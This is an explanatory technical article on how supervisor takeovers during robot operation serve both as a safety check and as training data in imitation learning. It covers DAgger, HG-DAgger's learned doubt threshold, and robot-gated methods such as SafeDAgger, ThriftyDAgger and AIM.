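# Human Interventions During Robot Operation as Oversight and Training Signal

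## Background on robots that act while a person watches

A robot arm is clearing a table on its own while a person sits beside it with one hand near a stop button. The arm has to move a half-full mug to a shelf, but its gripper closes on the rim instead of the handle. The mug tilts, and the arm starts to carry it over an open laptop. While the arm keeps moving, the person has to notice that the movement is wrong, decide whether it is wrong enough to act on (the grip may hold), and then press the button or pick up a controller and steer the arm back.

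The supervisor is the person who watches the robot as it acts. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to stop, correct or replace the robot's action while the robot is running. A takeover is an intervention in which the supervisor has sole control until handing it back.

A supervisor who takes over a robot about to spill a drink on a laptop can prevent the damage. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, lists human takeover as a safety mechanism, alongside constraints, monitoring and recovery. If the robot logged its camera images and the supervisor's commands at each moment, engineers can also train on that log, and the next version of the program may grip the cup by its handle.

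These two uses conflict slightly. A supervisor who cares only about preventing harm should step in at the first doubt, but an early takeover also keeps the robot out of the trouble that would have followed, so the log contains no examples of recovering from it. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) faced this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they trained a small drone to fly through a forest. Their pilot could take over or force an emergency landing before a crash, so the training data covered only situations inside a "safe" region. They argue that their training method's guarantees still hold, provided the drone can learn a policy that stays inside that region.

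### Policies, control steps and action chunks

A policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The robot runs the policy in a loop, reading its sensors, computing an action, and executing it. A control step is one cycle in which the robot receives and executes a command.

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy the demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The dataset pairs each recorded observation with the action the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the policy to match those actions. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Interventions can be used in either kind of learning, but the results in the rest of this section all concern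 imitation.

Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that current policies issue 5 to 50 commands per second, so a control step lasts 20 to 200 milliseconds. The command is nearly always a position, such as a set of joint angles. A much faster servo loop, running up to 1,000 times a second, turns that position into motor torque. The servo loop responds the same way to intended contact and to an obstacle. If something blocks the arm, the torque grows with the gap between the target and actual positions until the obstacle gives way or a limit trips.

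Human oversight matters more when the robot's policy can be misled by faulty or hostile input, such as a smeared camera lens or a sign placed in view to change the robot's behavior. The robot's low-level controllers execute whatever target the policy gives them, good or bad, so the supervisor may be the last check before the arm moves.

A robot can run slower than its nominal command rate. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small arm with an intended rate of 30 commands per second and a measured rate of 18.5 to 19.9 in bench tests. A robot may also observe its surroundings less often than it issues commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to Zhang and Deng, one pass through such a network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, which is too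 slow to make a new decision 50 times a second. The network therefore outputs several future actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries them out while the network computes the next chunk. Typical chunks last half a second to two seconds. At 50 commands per second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second of movement, all computed from a single observation.

Robots often execute only the beginning of a chunk of predicted actions before replacing it. The humanoid policy in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 actions, executes 8, and then takes a new image. Each pass through the network takes about 0.14 seconds. Executing fewer actions from each chunk lets the robot respond sooner but requires more computation.

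The actions a robot executes from a chunk can't respond to anything that happens after the camera image they were computed from. If the mug slips just after that image is captured, the robot still executes the remaining commands. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how out of date the images are using observation staleness, the average time between capturing an image and executing an action computed from it. Suppose the robot executes H actions per chunk and waits L control steps for the network to finish. The first action is L steps out of date and the last is L + H − 1, so the average is (H − 1)/2 + L. With 50-millisecond steps, a 100-millisecond wait and five actions per chunk, the average is four steps, or 200 milliseconds.

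Delays of this size can reduce success when the target is moving. Wen and colleagues tested policies in simulation on targets moving at 10 centimetres per second. A network delay of 100 milliseconds cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but on another only from 86.5% to 74.0%. Stale images most affected the tasks that required precise placement, while pauses affected those that required continuous motion. A supervisor's reaction time adds further delay, and the robot keeps executing the chunk until the stop command arrives.

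### Why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning works if the robot meets the same sorts of situation as the demonstrator did, but the robot's own actions determine what it meets next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) built their analysis on the fact that a policy influences its own future inputs, which breaks the assumption in standard supervised learning that training and test data come from the same distribution.

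The forest drone, for example, learns from a human pilot who avoids trees early, so most of the recorded flying is straight, with trees off to the side. The learned controller flies slightly worse than the pilot. Eventually it heads directly for a trunk, closer than the pilot ever was, and needs a hard turn that isn't in its training data. A small error has put the drone in a situation where larger errors are likely, and those take it even further from the situations it was trained on.

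More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recorded a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space, and trained a simple linear controller on the recordings. Adding laps did not reduce how often the controller fell off. The laps were much alike, and a good driver's laps contain few recoveries from mistakes.

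The classic theoretical result says how bad this can get. Let T be the number of control steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the situations that the expert visits. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is roughly Tε. After that mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, up to T of them, and may err at each one. Multiplying the two gives up to roughly T²ε expected errors, so a task that lasts twice as long can produce four times as many.

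A 20-second task at 50 commands per second has T = 1,000 steps. If a policy deviates once in 10,000 steps and each deviation spoils only one step, the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.1. The bound allows 100. This is a worst case, and Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches it, but in many real tasks small errors do less harm. For example, a robot carrying a mug to a shelf can usually still get it there after drifting 2 millimetres off course.

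With action chunks of 50 commands, the robot makes only 20 decisions to issue the same 1,000 commands. Zhang and Deng give this as one reason chunking reduces compounding error. The drawback, as described above, is that the robot does not respond to new observations while it executes a chunk.

### DAgger

The 2010 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the demonstrations. The robot runs that policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches, good or bad, with the right action. The engineers add these state-action pairs to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy, and repeat. In the racing game, the car almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of DAgger and never did after 15.

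Under DAgger's assumptions the square disappears:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant.

In this formula, ε is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on the states pooled from all the rounds, including those the robot reached through its own mistakes. This ε is different from the one above and may well be larger.

DAgger's guarantee is strong only when mistakes are recoverable, because it depends on the factor u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the error grows linearly with the task length T. If the robot has just tipped the mug over the laptop, no expert can undo it, so u may be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

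Other assumptions are more restrictive than they look. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, so the 20-second task would need a thousand or more, while the racing experiment ran 20. The simplest form of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round (a version for finite data exists, but requires more rounds). It also requires a strongly convex training loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single low point. Regularized linear regression meets this condition, but deep networks generally don't. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good, not necessarily the last one.

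How much DAgger helps therefore has to be tested in practice, and the results are mixed. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a drone test in which, on 60 shared missions, the DAgger policy succeeded in 12 and the behaviour-cloned policies in none. Further rounds of training did not add to this gain. Flying alone and without a runtime safety shield, the first-round policy completed 21.1% of 180 test missions, the second-round policy 12.8%, and the third-round versions between 11.1% and 15.6%. Yet success during the training flights, in which the expert did part of the flying, rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third, so those flights alone would have made the drone seem much closer to ready than it was.

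Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, doubted DAgger's advantage on other grounds. They compared it with plain demonstrations on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, which are small simulated mazes with a goal and some penalty squares. DAgger did better when the policy was a simple linear classifier, but both methods reached the expert's level at the same speed when the policy was a deep decision tree, which is flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour. They also point out that a bad early policy spends much of its time in places that will not matter once the robot knows the task, and that the recovery moves needed there can be harder to learn than the task itself. This is a fair objection to collecting every mistake, but the grid worlds were an easy test because a 15-by-15 grid is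 small enough for demonstrations to cover, unlike a real setting such as a kitchen.

### Labelling without control

DAgger's expert was originally a mathematical function that returns the right action for any state. A human expert has to produce that action while the robot does something else, and people are bad at this.

Ross and colleagues found that pilots had trouble correcting a forest drone they were not controlling. After the first round, the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick to indicate what it should have been doing. The computer recorded these commands but did not send them to the drone. Pilots could easily choose between left and right, but they struggled to judge how far to turn because they never saw the drone respond, and they tended to turn too much. Their corrections were also late, because they had to see the drone swerve towards a tree before indicating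 the opposite turn. The team added a line on the video to show roughly where the current joystick command would lead, and let pilots label the footage afterwards at a third of its original speed. Slow replay gives better labels, but it cannot prevent a crash during the flight.

In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people each trained a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by steering it through demonstrations and once by labelling its behaviour after the fact. With 60 recorded runs, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on labels 40%. The participants' labels were often inconsistent. Ten people and one task are limited evidence, but the paper's simulations suggest that systematic errors in the labels were to blame, since both methods coped with random errors when given more data. Random errors average out, whereas a policy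 trained on labels that consistently oversteer will learn to oversteer.

Sharing control with the person does not solve the problem either. In its general form, DAgger can switch control randomly between the expert and the policy at each step of data collection. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that a person at the controls perceives this switching as lag and overcorrects. People steer well when they can see and feel the effect of their last command. HG-DAgger therefore starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations, lets the supervisor decide when to take over, and gives the supervisor sole control until the robot is safe again. Each round adds only the commands recorded during these takeovers to the original demonstrations and earlier takeover data, and the next policy trains on all of it.

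## HG-DAgger step by step

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) on a driving task. A car has to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without hitting them or leaving the road. A gate is the rule or person that decides at each moment whether the policy or the supervisor controls the robot. In DAgger the gate is a weighted coin toss, while in HG-DAgger it is the person watching.

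The driving policy gets no camera images. Its input is seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane. Its output is a steering angle and a speed. Training goes like this:

1. A person drives the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording by behaviour cloning.
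2. The policy drives while the person watches.
3. When the person sees that the car has got into a dangerous situation, they take the wheel. At that moment the software logs how uncertain the policy is, a quantity explained below.
4. The person steers the car back to a safe and stable position. The software records each command together with the seven numbers at that moment. These corrective actions are the only new training data.
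5. The person hands control back, and the policy drives on until the next takeover or the end of the run.
6. After several runs, the engineers add the new corrective actions to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

When the last round is over, the final policy drives without a supervisor.

### The gate, the rollout policy and the data set

Let x be the full state of the world at one control step, including where the car is, how fast it is moving and where the obstacles are. The permitted set P contains every state in which the supervisor considers it safe to leave the policy in control. The gate is then

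g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x is inside P.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) introduced the term for the states in which a fixed mathematical rule lets the policy act. In HG-DAgger, P exists only in the supervisor's judgement, and the takeovers are the only evidence of where its boundary lies.

A rollout is one run of the robot. During the rollouts of round i, the combined system of person and policy acts according to

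π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o).

Here π_H(x) is the command the human gives in state x, and π_N(o) is the command from the current policy (N stands for "novice"). Since g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero, so the car executes either the human's command or the policy's, not a blend of the two.

The policy's command depends only on the observation o, which consists of seven numbers, while the supervisor can see the whole scene. If the supervisor swerves to avoid something the seven numbers don't reflect, such as a pedestrian, the log pairs an ordinary observation with a violent steering command. Training on that pair won't teach the policy when to swerve.

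The data set from round i is

D_i = { (o, π_H(x)) : g(x) = 1 and x is in ξ_i },

where ξ_i is the sequence of all states the car passed through in that round's rollouts. So for every visited state in which the supervisor had control, the software stores the observation and the supervisor's command. The pool D starts as the cloning data and grows by D_i after each round.

HG-DAgger adds nothing to the pool from states in which the policy had control, whether it was driving well or badly. DAgger would ask the expert to label all of those states. HG-DAgger gives up those labels to get better ones. The initial demonstrations show normal driving and the takeovers show how to recover it, so in theory a policy trained on both should stay close to the supervisor's usual path and return when it strays.

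The gate formula simplifies what people do. In the formula, control returns to the policy as soon as the car crosses back into P. A real supervisor keeps control until the car is settled, so the person can be driving on the way back at the same position where the policy was driving on the way out. The decision to take over can also depend on more than the current state. *Q-OIL* (2026), an analysis of recorded human interventions, found that takeovers tended to follow a stretch of stalled or declining progress, which can't be detected from a single state.

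One drawback of handing control back in the middle of a task is that the policy continues from a situation it might never have reached alone. To avoid this, *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ended the run after each intervention when training two-armed robots on long tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger.

### Doubt and the learned threshold

HG-DAgger also produces an estimate of P that a computer can use. The estimate relies on the policy being an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks that learn the same task and whose outputs the software combines into one command. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful, but their outputs spread out where data are thin because each network extrapolates differently.

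Doubt is a measure of this spread. For an observation o, let C be the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. Its main diagonal holds the variance of each output. The doubt is the length of the vector made of those variances:

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

The car has two outputs, so the doubt is √(v₁² + v₂²), where v₁ is the variance in steering and v₂ is the variance in speed. If v₁ is 0.03 and v₂ is 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. Because v₁ and v₂ are variances, doubling the disagreement between the networks quadruples the doubt. The doubt also depends on the units of each output, so a value of 0.05 has no meaning on its own, and the engineers need a threshold that suits the particular policy.

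Menda and colleagues reason that disagreement between networks can indicate danger because experts avoid places where things go wrong, so their demonstrations contain few states near a crash. A state unlike anything in the data is therefore more likely to be near one. This is plausible for a careful driver, but an empty car park may be harmless even if it is unfamiliar, and familiar places such as busy junctions may still be dangerous.

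*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each failure from simulated driving. In one run, the car in front turned sharply right and the person judged that an intervention was needed, but the ensemble's variance gave no warning. In another, the variance crossed its threshold on a curve, although the person trusted the policy to handle it and the policy was driving correctly. Cai and colleagues chose these runs to motivate their own method, so the examples show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

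Menda and colleagues left engineers to tune the doubt threshold by hand. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still describes this kind of threshold as difficult to design in advance. Kelly and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from the supervisor's interventions. Each time the supervisor takes over, the software logs the policy's doubt at that moment. When training ends, the threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log.

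Suppose the log holds eight values, in the order in which the takeovers happened (the numbers are invented):

0.41, 0.36, 0.38, 0.29, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14.

The last quarter is the last two entries, so τ = (0.18 + 0.14)/2 = 0.16. What matters is when an entry was made, not how large it is. (The formula printed in the paper is off by one: with entries numbered from 1, it adds up the last three and divides by two. The accompanying text says the final 25%.)

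The mean of all eight values would be 0.28, a much more permissive threshold, because the early entries come from early policies, whose networks had seen less data and disagreed more. Kelly and colleagues want a threshold for the final policy, and the policies at the last takeovers resemble it most. Using only those takeovers leaves a smaller sample, so one bad reading can change τ substantially. If the supervisor had been distracted at the eighth takeover and the software had logged 0.30 instead of 0.14, τ would have risen from 0.16 to 0.24.

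The estimated permitted set contains every state whose doubt is at most τ. In the example, a state with a doubt of 0.12 counts as safe and one with 0.20 does not. The 2018 experiments used τ only to assess the finished policy. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a later system could also use it while driving, to switch to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds τ.

### The driving experiment

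Kelly and colleagues ran the task in simulation and on a real car. They placed the obstacle cars about 30 metres apart, varied each gap by up to 5 metres, and chose each obstacle's lane at random. The real car was a production MG-GS fitted with lidar and precise positioning, but the two-lane road and the obstacles were still simulated. One person sat in the car as a safety driver. Another, who could see the simulated road and obstacles, supervised the policy with a separate steering wheel and pedals. The supervisor took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button.

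The comparison covered HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled control steps, and then went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. For behaviour cloning, the extra labels came from more ordinary demonstrations. For DAgger, the chance that the car would execute the driver's command at any given step started at 85% and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so in the fifth round the car would have executed only about 44% of the driver's commands.

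HG-DAgger used fewer than 2,000 labels in its last round because by then the policy was avoiding danger without much help. That is a good sign, but two methods with the same number of labels can take very different amounts of a person's time. A cloning demonstration produces a label at every step, while an HG-DAgger supervisor produces none when the policy drives well but still has to watch. As the policy improves, the supervisor has to watch longer for each new label.

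In simulation tests using the same eight obstacle layouts for every policy, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by both collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag from switching began to make the drivers' commands worse as the policy's share of control grew. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

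The researchers then tested the threshold by starting the final policy in states inside and outside the estimated permitted set, with the car moving at 4 to 5 metres per second and pointing within 15 degrees of straight ahead. These limits excluded starting states so dangerous that any sensible measure would have flagged them.

| Where the run started | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Average time off the road |
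|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

The collision rate was 12 times higher outside the set than inside it, and the departure rate was 20 times higher, so doubt separated risky states from less risky ones that looked similar. The states inside the set were still not safe in any ordinary sense, since the policy hit something about once every 1.6 kilometres there.

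On the real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. HG-DAgger's steering angles were also 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's were, as measured by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is smaller when two distributions overlap more.

Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the car for statistically firm conclusions. Judging by the reported counts and rates, each policy drove only about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's true collision rate had matched DAgger's observed rate of roughly one per kilometre, it would still have had about a 37% chance of finishing without a collision. The difference between six departures and none is less likely to be due to chance, but the test used only five obstacle layouts, and a policy that misjudges one bend around an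 obstacle may do so every time.

HG-DAgger also did best in an independent comparison on a smaller scale. *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a one-tenth-scale race car. The cloned policy covered 6.4 metres, DAgger 8.5 metres and HG-DAgger 37.7 metres, and none of them finished a lap. When the demonstrations came from a faster expert, averaging 8.2 metres per second in simulation, HG-DAgger failed along with the other two. The expert was a program that took over as soon as its own steering or speed command differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The study therefore supports HG-DAgger's way of collecting data but does not test whether a person can take over in time.

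HG-DAgger is still used on robots far more complicated than the 2018 car. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a vision-language-action model for folding clothes, learns from takeovers in a procedure modelled on HG-DAgger. Hu and colleagues used HG-DAgger as a baseline on the two-armed robots. Their own method did better, but HG-DAgger beat training on ordinary demonstrations with the same amount of human-collected data.

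### When the supervisor reacts late

During training, HG-DAgger relies on the supervisor to prevent accidents. Kelly and colleagues therefore say in the paper's first footnote that the method does not suit real-world domains in which the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

They don't specify a number for "quickly", and no single number would work, because the time available depends on the task. The supervisor has to notice the error, respond, and complete the correction while it can still work. At 5 metres per second, the car travels 5 metres during a one-second delay, more than the 4-metre length of an obstacle car. That may be tolerable with obstacles 30 metres apart, but much less so with obstacles 10 metres apart. Noticing the error can also be harder than responding to it. A robot arm that has gripped a mug badly may look fine until the mug starts to slip,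 so fast reflexes don't help before then.

The driving task in the 2018 experiment met the footnote's condition fairly comfortably, so the experiment provides little evidence of how demanding that condition is. The road was simple and the obstacles were widely spaced. The obstacles were also simulated, so a late takeover on the real car could cause a recorded collision but no damage, and the safety driver was there for real hazards.

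A late takeover does harm even without a crash, because it changes what the software records. Suppose the car starts to drift at time t₀ and the supervisor takes over at t₁. The gate should switch to 1 as soon as the state leaves the permitted set, but the policy actually keeps control until t₁, so the log has no labels between t₀ and t₁. The first correction is recorded when the car is already well off course. A policy trained on such takeovers therefore gets examples of recovering from a large drift, but none of the small correction that would have prevented it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found in simulation that HG-DAgger policies did worse as the takeovers in their training data came later.

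The same delay affects the threshold, because the software logs doubt at t₁ instead of t₀. Doubt will usually rise as the car moves away from the situations in its training data, so the logged value will usually be too high. Suppose that in the takeovers behind the last two entries in the example, 0.18 and 0.14, doubt was only 0.10 and 0.08 when the car began to drift. A threshold based on those earlier moments would be 0.09 instead of 0.16. With the threshold at 0.16, the method counts a state with a doubt of 0.12 as safe, even though the car was already drifting by the time doubt reached that level in both takeovers.

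The threshold can also be too strict. If the car drifts through an unfamiliar patch and reaches a familiar one before the supervisor reacts, the logged doubt will be too low, which lowers the threshold. τ therefore reflects how quickly the supervisor reacted as well as how risky the states were. A slower person supervising the same policy on the same road would probably produce a different estimate of which states are safe.

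Using only the last quarter of the log may make this worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that supervisors may come to trust an improving policy and wait to see whether it recovers by itself. If so, the last takeovers have the longest delays, and their log entries determine τ.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the learned threshold is not arbitrary. Kelly and colleagues used doubt to draw risk maps for 40 random obstacle layouts, marking each point of the scene as safe or unsafe, and compared the maps with the actual positions of the obstacles and road edges. The learned threshold was close to the best possible value on every measure they examined. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe, and lowering it made safe areas count as dangerous.

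But this test was poor at detecting alarms that came too late. It counted a point as free if it was on the road and outside every obstacle, so a point one metre behind a stationary car was free even for a car approaching too fast to stop. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that a collision is already inevitable at some free points. A threshold that raises the alarm only at such points could score well on the maps yet always warn too late to prevent a collision.

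Engineers can remove some of the delay afterwards. In the version of HG-DAgger used in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a person reviews each failed run and marks the first control step where the policy made an error that led to the failure, and a scripted expert makes the correction from there. This works when the engineers can restore the robot and its surroundings to that earlier moment, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road. Correcting the threshold is easier, since the software could log doubt at every step and look up the value at the marked one. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), if the expert's first action after taking over is to undo the robot's last movement, the software lowers the threshold so that the next request for help comes sooner.

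Timing matters more if the threshold is used to call for help. A robot that alerts its supervisor when doubt reaches an uncorrected τ will do so at about the point where earlier supervisors had already taken control. The supervisor then needs time to react, so the robot is further off course when the correction starts than it was in the takeovers that set the threshold.

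## Robots that ask for help, and control shared with a person

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch every run from start to finish. In a robot-gated method, the robot's software decides when to ask for help, so the supervisor can do something else until a request arrives. At each control step, the software estimates how much help the policy needs and compares the estimate with a threshold. The methods differ mainly in what they estimate.

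### Disagreement and doubt

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predict whether the policy's next command will be far from the expert's. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network called the safety policy. Wherever the software has a command from both the policy and the expert, it can compute the deviation directly:

deviation = ‖π_N(o) − π_H(x)‖².

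A state counts as unsafe if the deviation is above a threshold. The safety policy learns to predict this label without seeing the expert's command. When it predicts "unsafe" during a run, the expert takes control, and the software adds only those states to the training data.

In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer expert labels than DAgger, and its policies drove more laps without a crash. The expert was a program that could read the simulator's full state. Zhang and Cho measured the policy's deviation from the expert in steering only, although the policy also controlled the brake. If the policy steers exactly as the expert would but fails to brake behind a stopped car, the deviation is zero, and the safety policy learns to classify that state as safe.

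With a single threshold, control can also switch back and forth between the robot and the person when the estimate stays close to the threshold. LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger but sets a stricter condition for returning control to the robot than for asking for help, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues explain in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021). A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way. EnsembleDAgger uses a different estimate, the variance among an ensemble's outputs, which is similar to the doubt measure HG-DAgger records.

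Hoque and colleagues object to both kinds of estimate. The networks' outputs may agree in a familiar state even when a small error matters, as in the last few centimetres of moving a fork to someone's mouth. Disagreement with the expert, in turn, can be large but harmless. Two quite different paths through open air may both bring the gripper to a cup, while a difference of a few millimetres during the grasp can make it miss.

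### ThriftyDAgger's two tests and its budget

ThriftyDAgger runs two tests at every control step and asks for help if either is positive. The novelty test uses ensemble variance, as EnsembleDAgger does. It is positive if the variance, averaged over the action's components, exceeds a threshold δ_h.

The risk test uses another network to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Risk is 1 − Q, and the software asks for help if risk exceeds β_h. The training target for Q is 1 if the robot is at the goal. Otherwise it is γ, a discount factor just below 1, times the Q of the next state and the policy's next action, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal.

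Because of the discount, the risk score depends on the number of steps to the goal as well as the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has Q = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so its risk score is 0.39. A robot 10 steps from the goal with a one-in-three chance of failing gets about the same score.

Engineers set δ_h and β_h indirectly by choosing a budget α_h, the fraction of control steps at which they want requests. The software sets each threshold at the (1 − α_h) quantile of the scores for states the policy has already visited. Hoque and colleagues used α_h = 0.01, so out of 10,000 recorded states about 100 lie above each threshold. Because either test can trigger a request, the total can reach twice the budget. In their simulation, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

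The budget reflects how much help is available, which may have little to do with how much the robot needs. If a robot with a poor policy needs help in 5% of the states it visits, two tests that each flag 1% of states can together flag at most two-fifths of the states where it needs help.

Control returns to the policy when the squared difference between its command and the supervisor's is below the average for the supervisor's states, and the risk is below the median for states the policy has visited. A robot that asked for help at the 99th percentile of risk therefore stays under the supervisor's control at least until its risk falls below the 50th.

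Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated arm that picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Every policy started from the same 30 demonstrations. The interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps, and behaviour cloning received a similar amount of extra human data.

| Method | What triggers an intervention | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help available, of 20 |
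|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No interventions | 24 | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement, stricter handback | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | The supervisor's judgement | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | Novelty | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | Risk | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 20 |

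ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may come partly from having more data. Its strict handback rule kept people at the controls for longer, and they gave 43.6 commands per successful training run, against 20.3 with HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar numbers of human commands and the gap shrank, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10.

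Whether longer interventions are a burden depends on how disruptive each switch is. Hoque and colleagues define the burden of a run as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of switches to the supervisor, I is the number of commands per intervention, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in control steps. SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 interventions and 19.8 commands per successful training run, which gives a burden of about 19.8 + 3.89L. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 and 43.6, or about 43.6 + 0.88L. The two are equal at L ≈ 8. ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden if a switch costs more than about eight steps, which is likely for someone who has to put down other work.

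### Learned agents that decide when to intervene

More recent methods learn when to intervene. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) of Cai and colleagues trains a network to score how likely an expert would be to step in. An expert first supervises two runs and takes over where necessary. For each state the expert corrected, the network is trained to output −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the current policy's action if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. The +1 target disappears once the policy has learned the right action for that state.

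A second training term passes scores back to earlier steps, so the score can rise before the policy makes a mistake. Without this term, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%. The robot asks for help when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for states it visited under its own control.

With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM succeeded 82% of the time, close to the expert's own 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a small grid world, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%. The limit on involvement counts watching and steering equally, which is fair if the supervisor's time is the main constraint, but it favours robot-gated methods. The HG-DAgger expert watched all 2,000 steps and controlled about 900 of them, while AIM's policy drove several thousand more steps with nobody watching.

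The experts in these tests were neural networks, which took over as soon as the robot's action differed from their own by more than the set amount. AIM therefore learned to predict disagreement, much as SafeDAgger does. These tests don't show whether it would learn good timing from a real person, who takes over late and lets harmless differences pass.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, replace much of the supervisor's work with a second policy. They start from HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method in which a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. Their software estimates a value V between 0 and 1 for how far the attempt has progressed. A low value alone doesn't trigger an intervention, because V often dips during normal contact or regrasping. The software looks for a lack of progress over the last K steps:

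R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔV_{t−i}), summed over i = 0 to K − 1.

Here ΔV is the change in value over one step, ε is the expected progress per step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose V has been stuck at 0.3 for three steps, with ε = 0.02 and γ_r = 0.9. The sum is 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.054, so R is 0.7 × 0.054 = 0.038. If V is stuck at 0.9 instead, R is only 0.005. The factor (1 − V) prevents needless interventions near the end of a task, but it also makes the trigger least sensitive at that stage, when a part may be jammed just short of its slot.

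When R is high enough, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a good state that the robot reached later in that run. A recovery policy then moves the arm towards that state. Across five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, average success was 88%, against 81% for HIL-SERL. The paper's headline gain of 8.6% is relative; the absolute difference is 7 percentage points. With 20 test runs per task, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

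In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the decision rule keeps learning while the policy improves. A scheduler chooses among the policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration, and CodePolicy, a program for the task that combines basic movements and gripper commands. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for using either of the two assisting controllers and for taking a long time.

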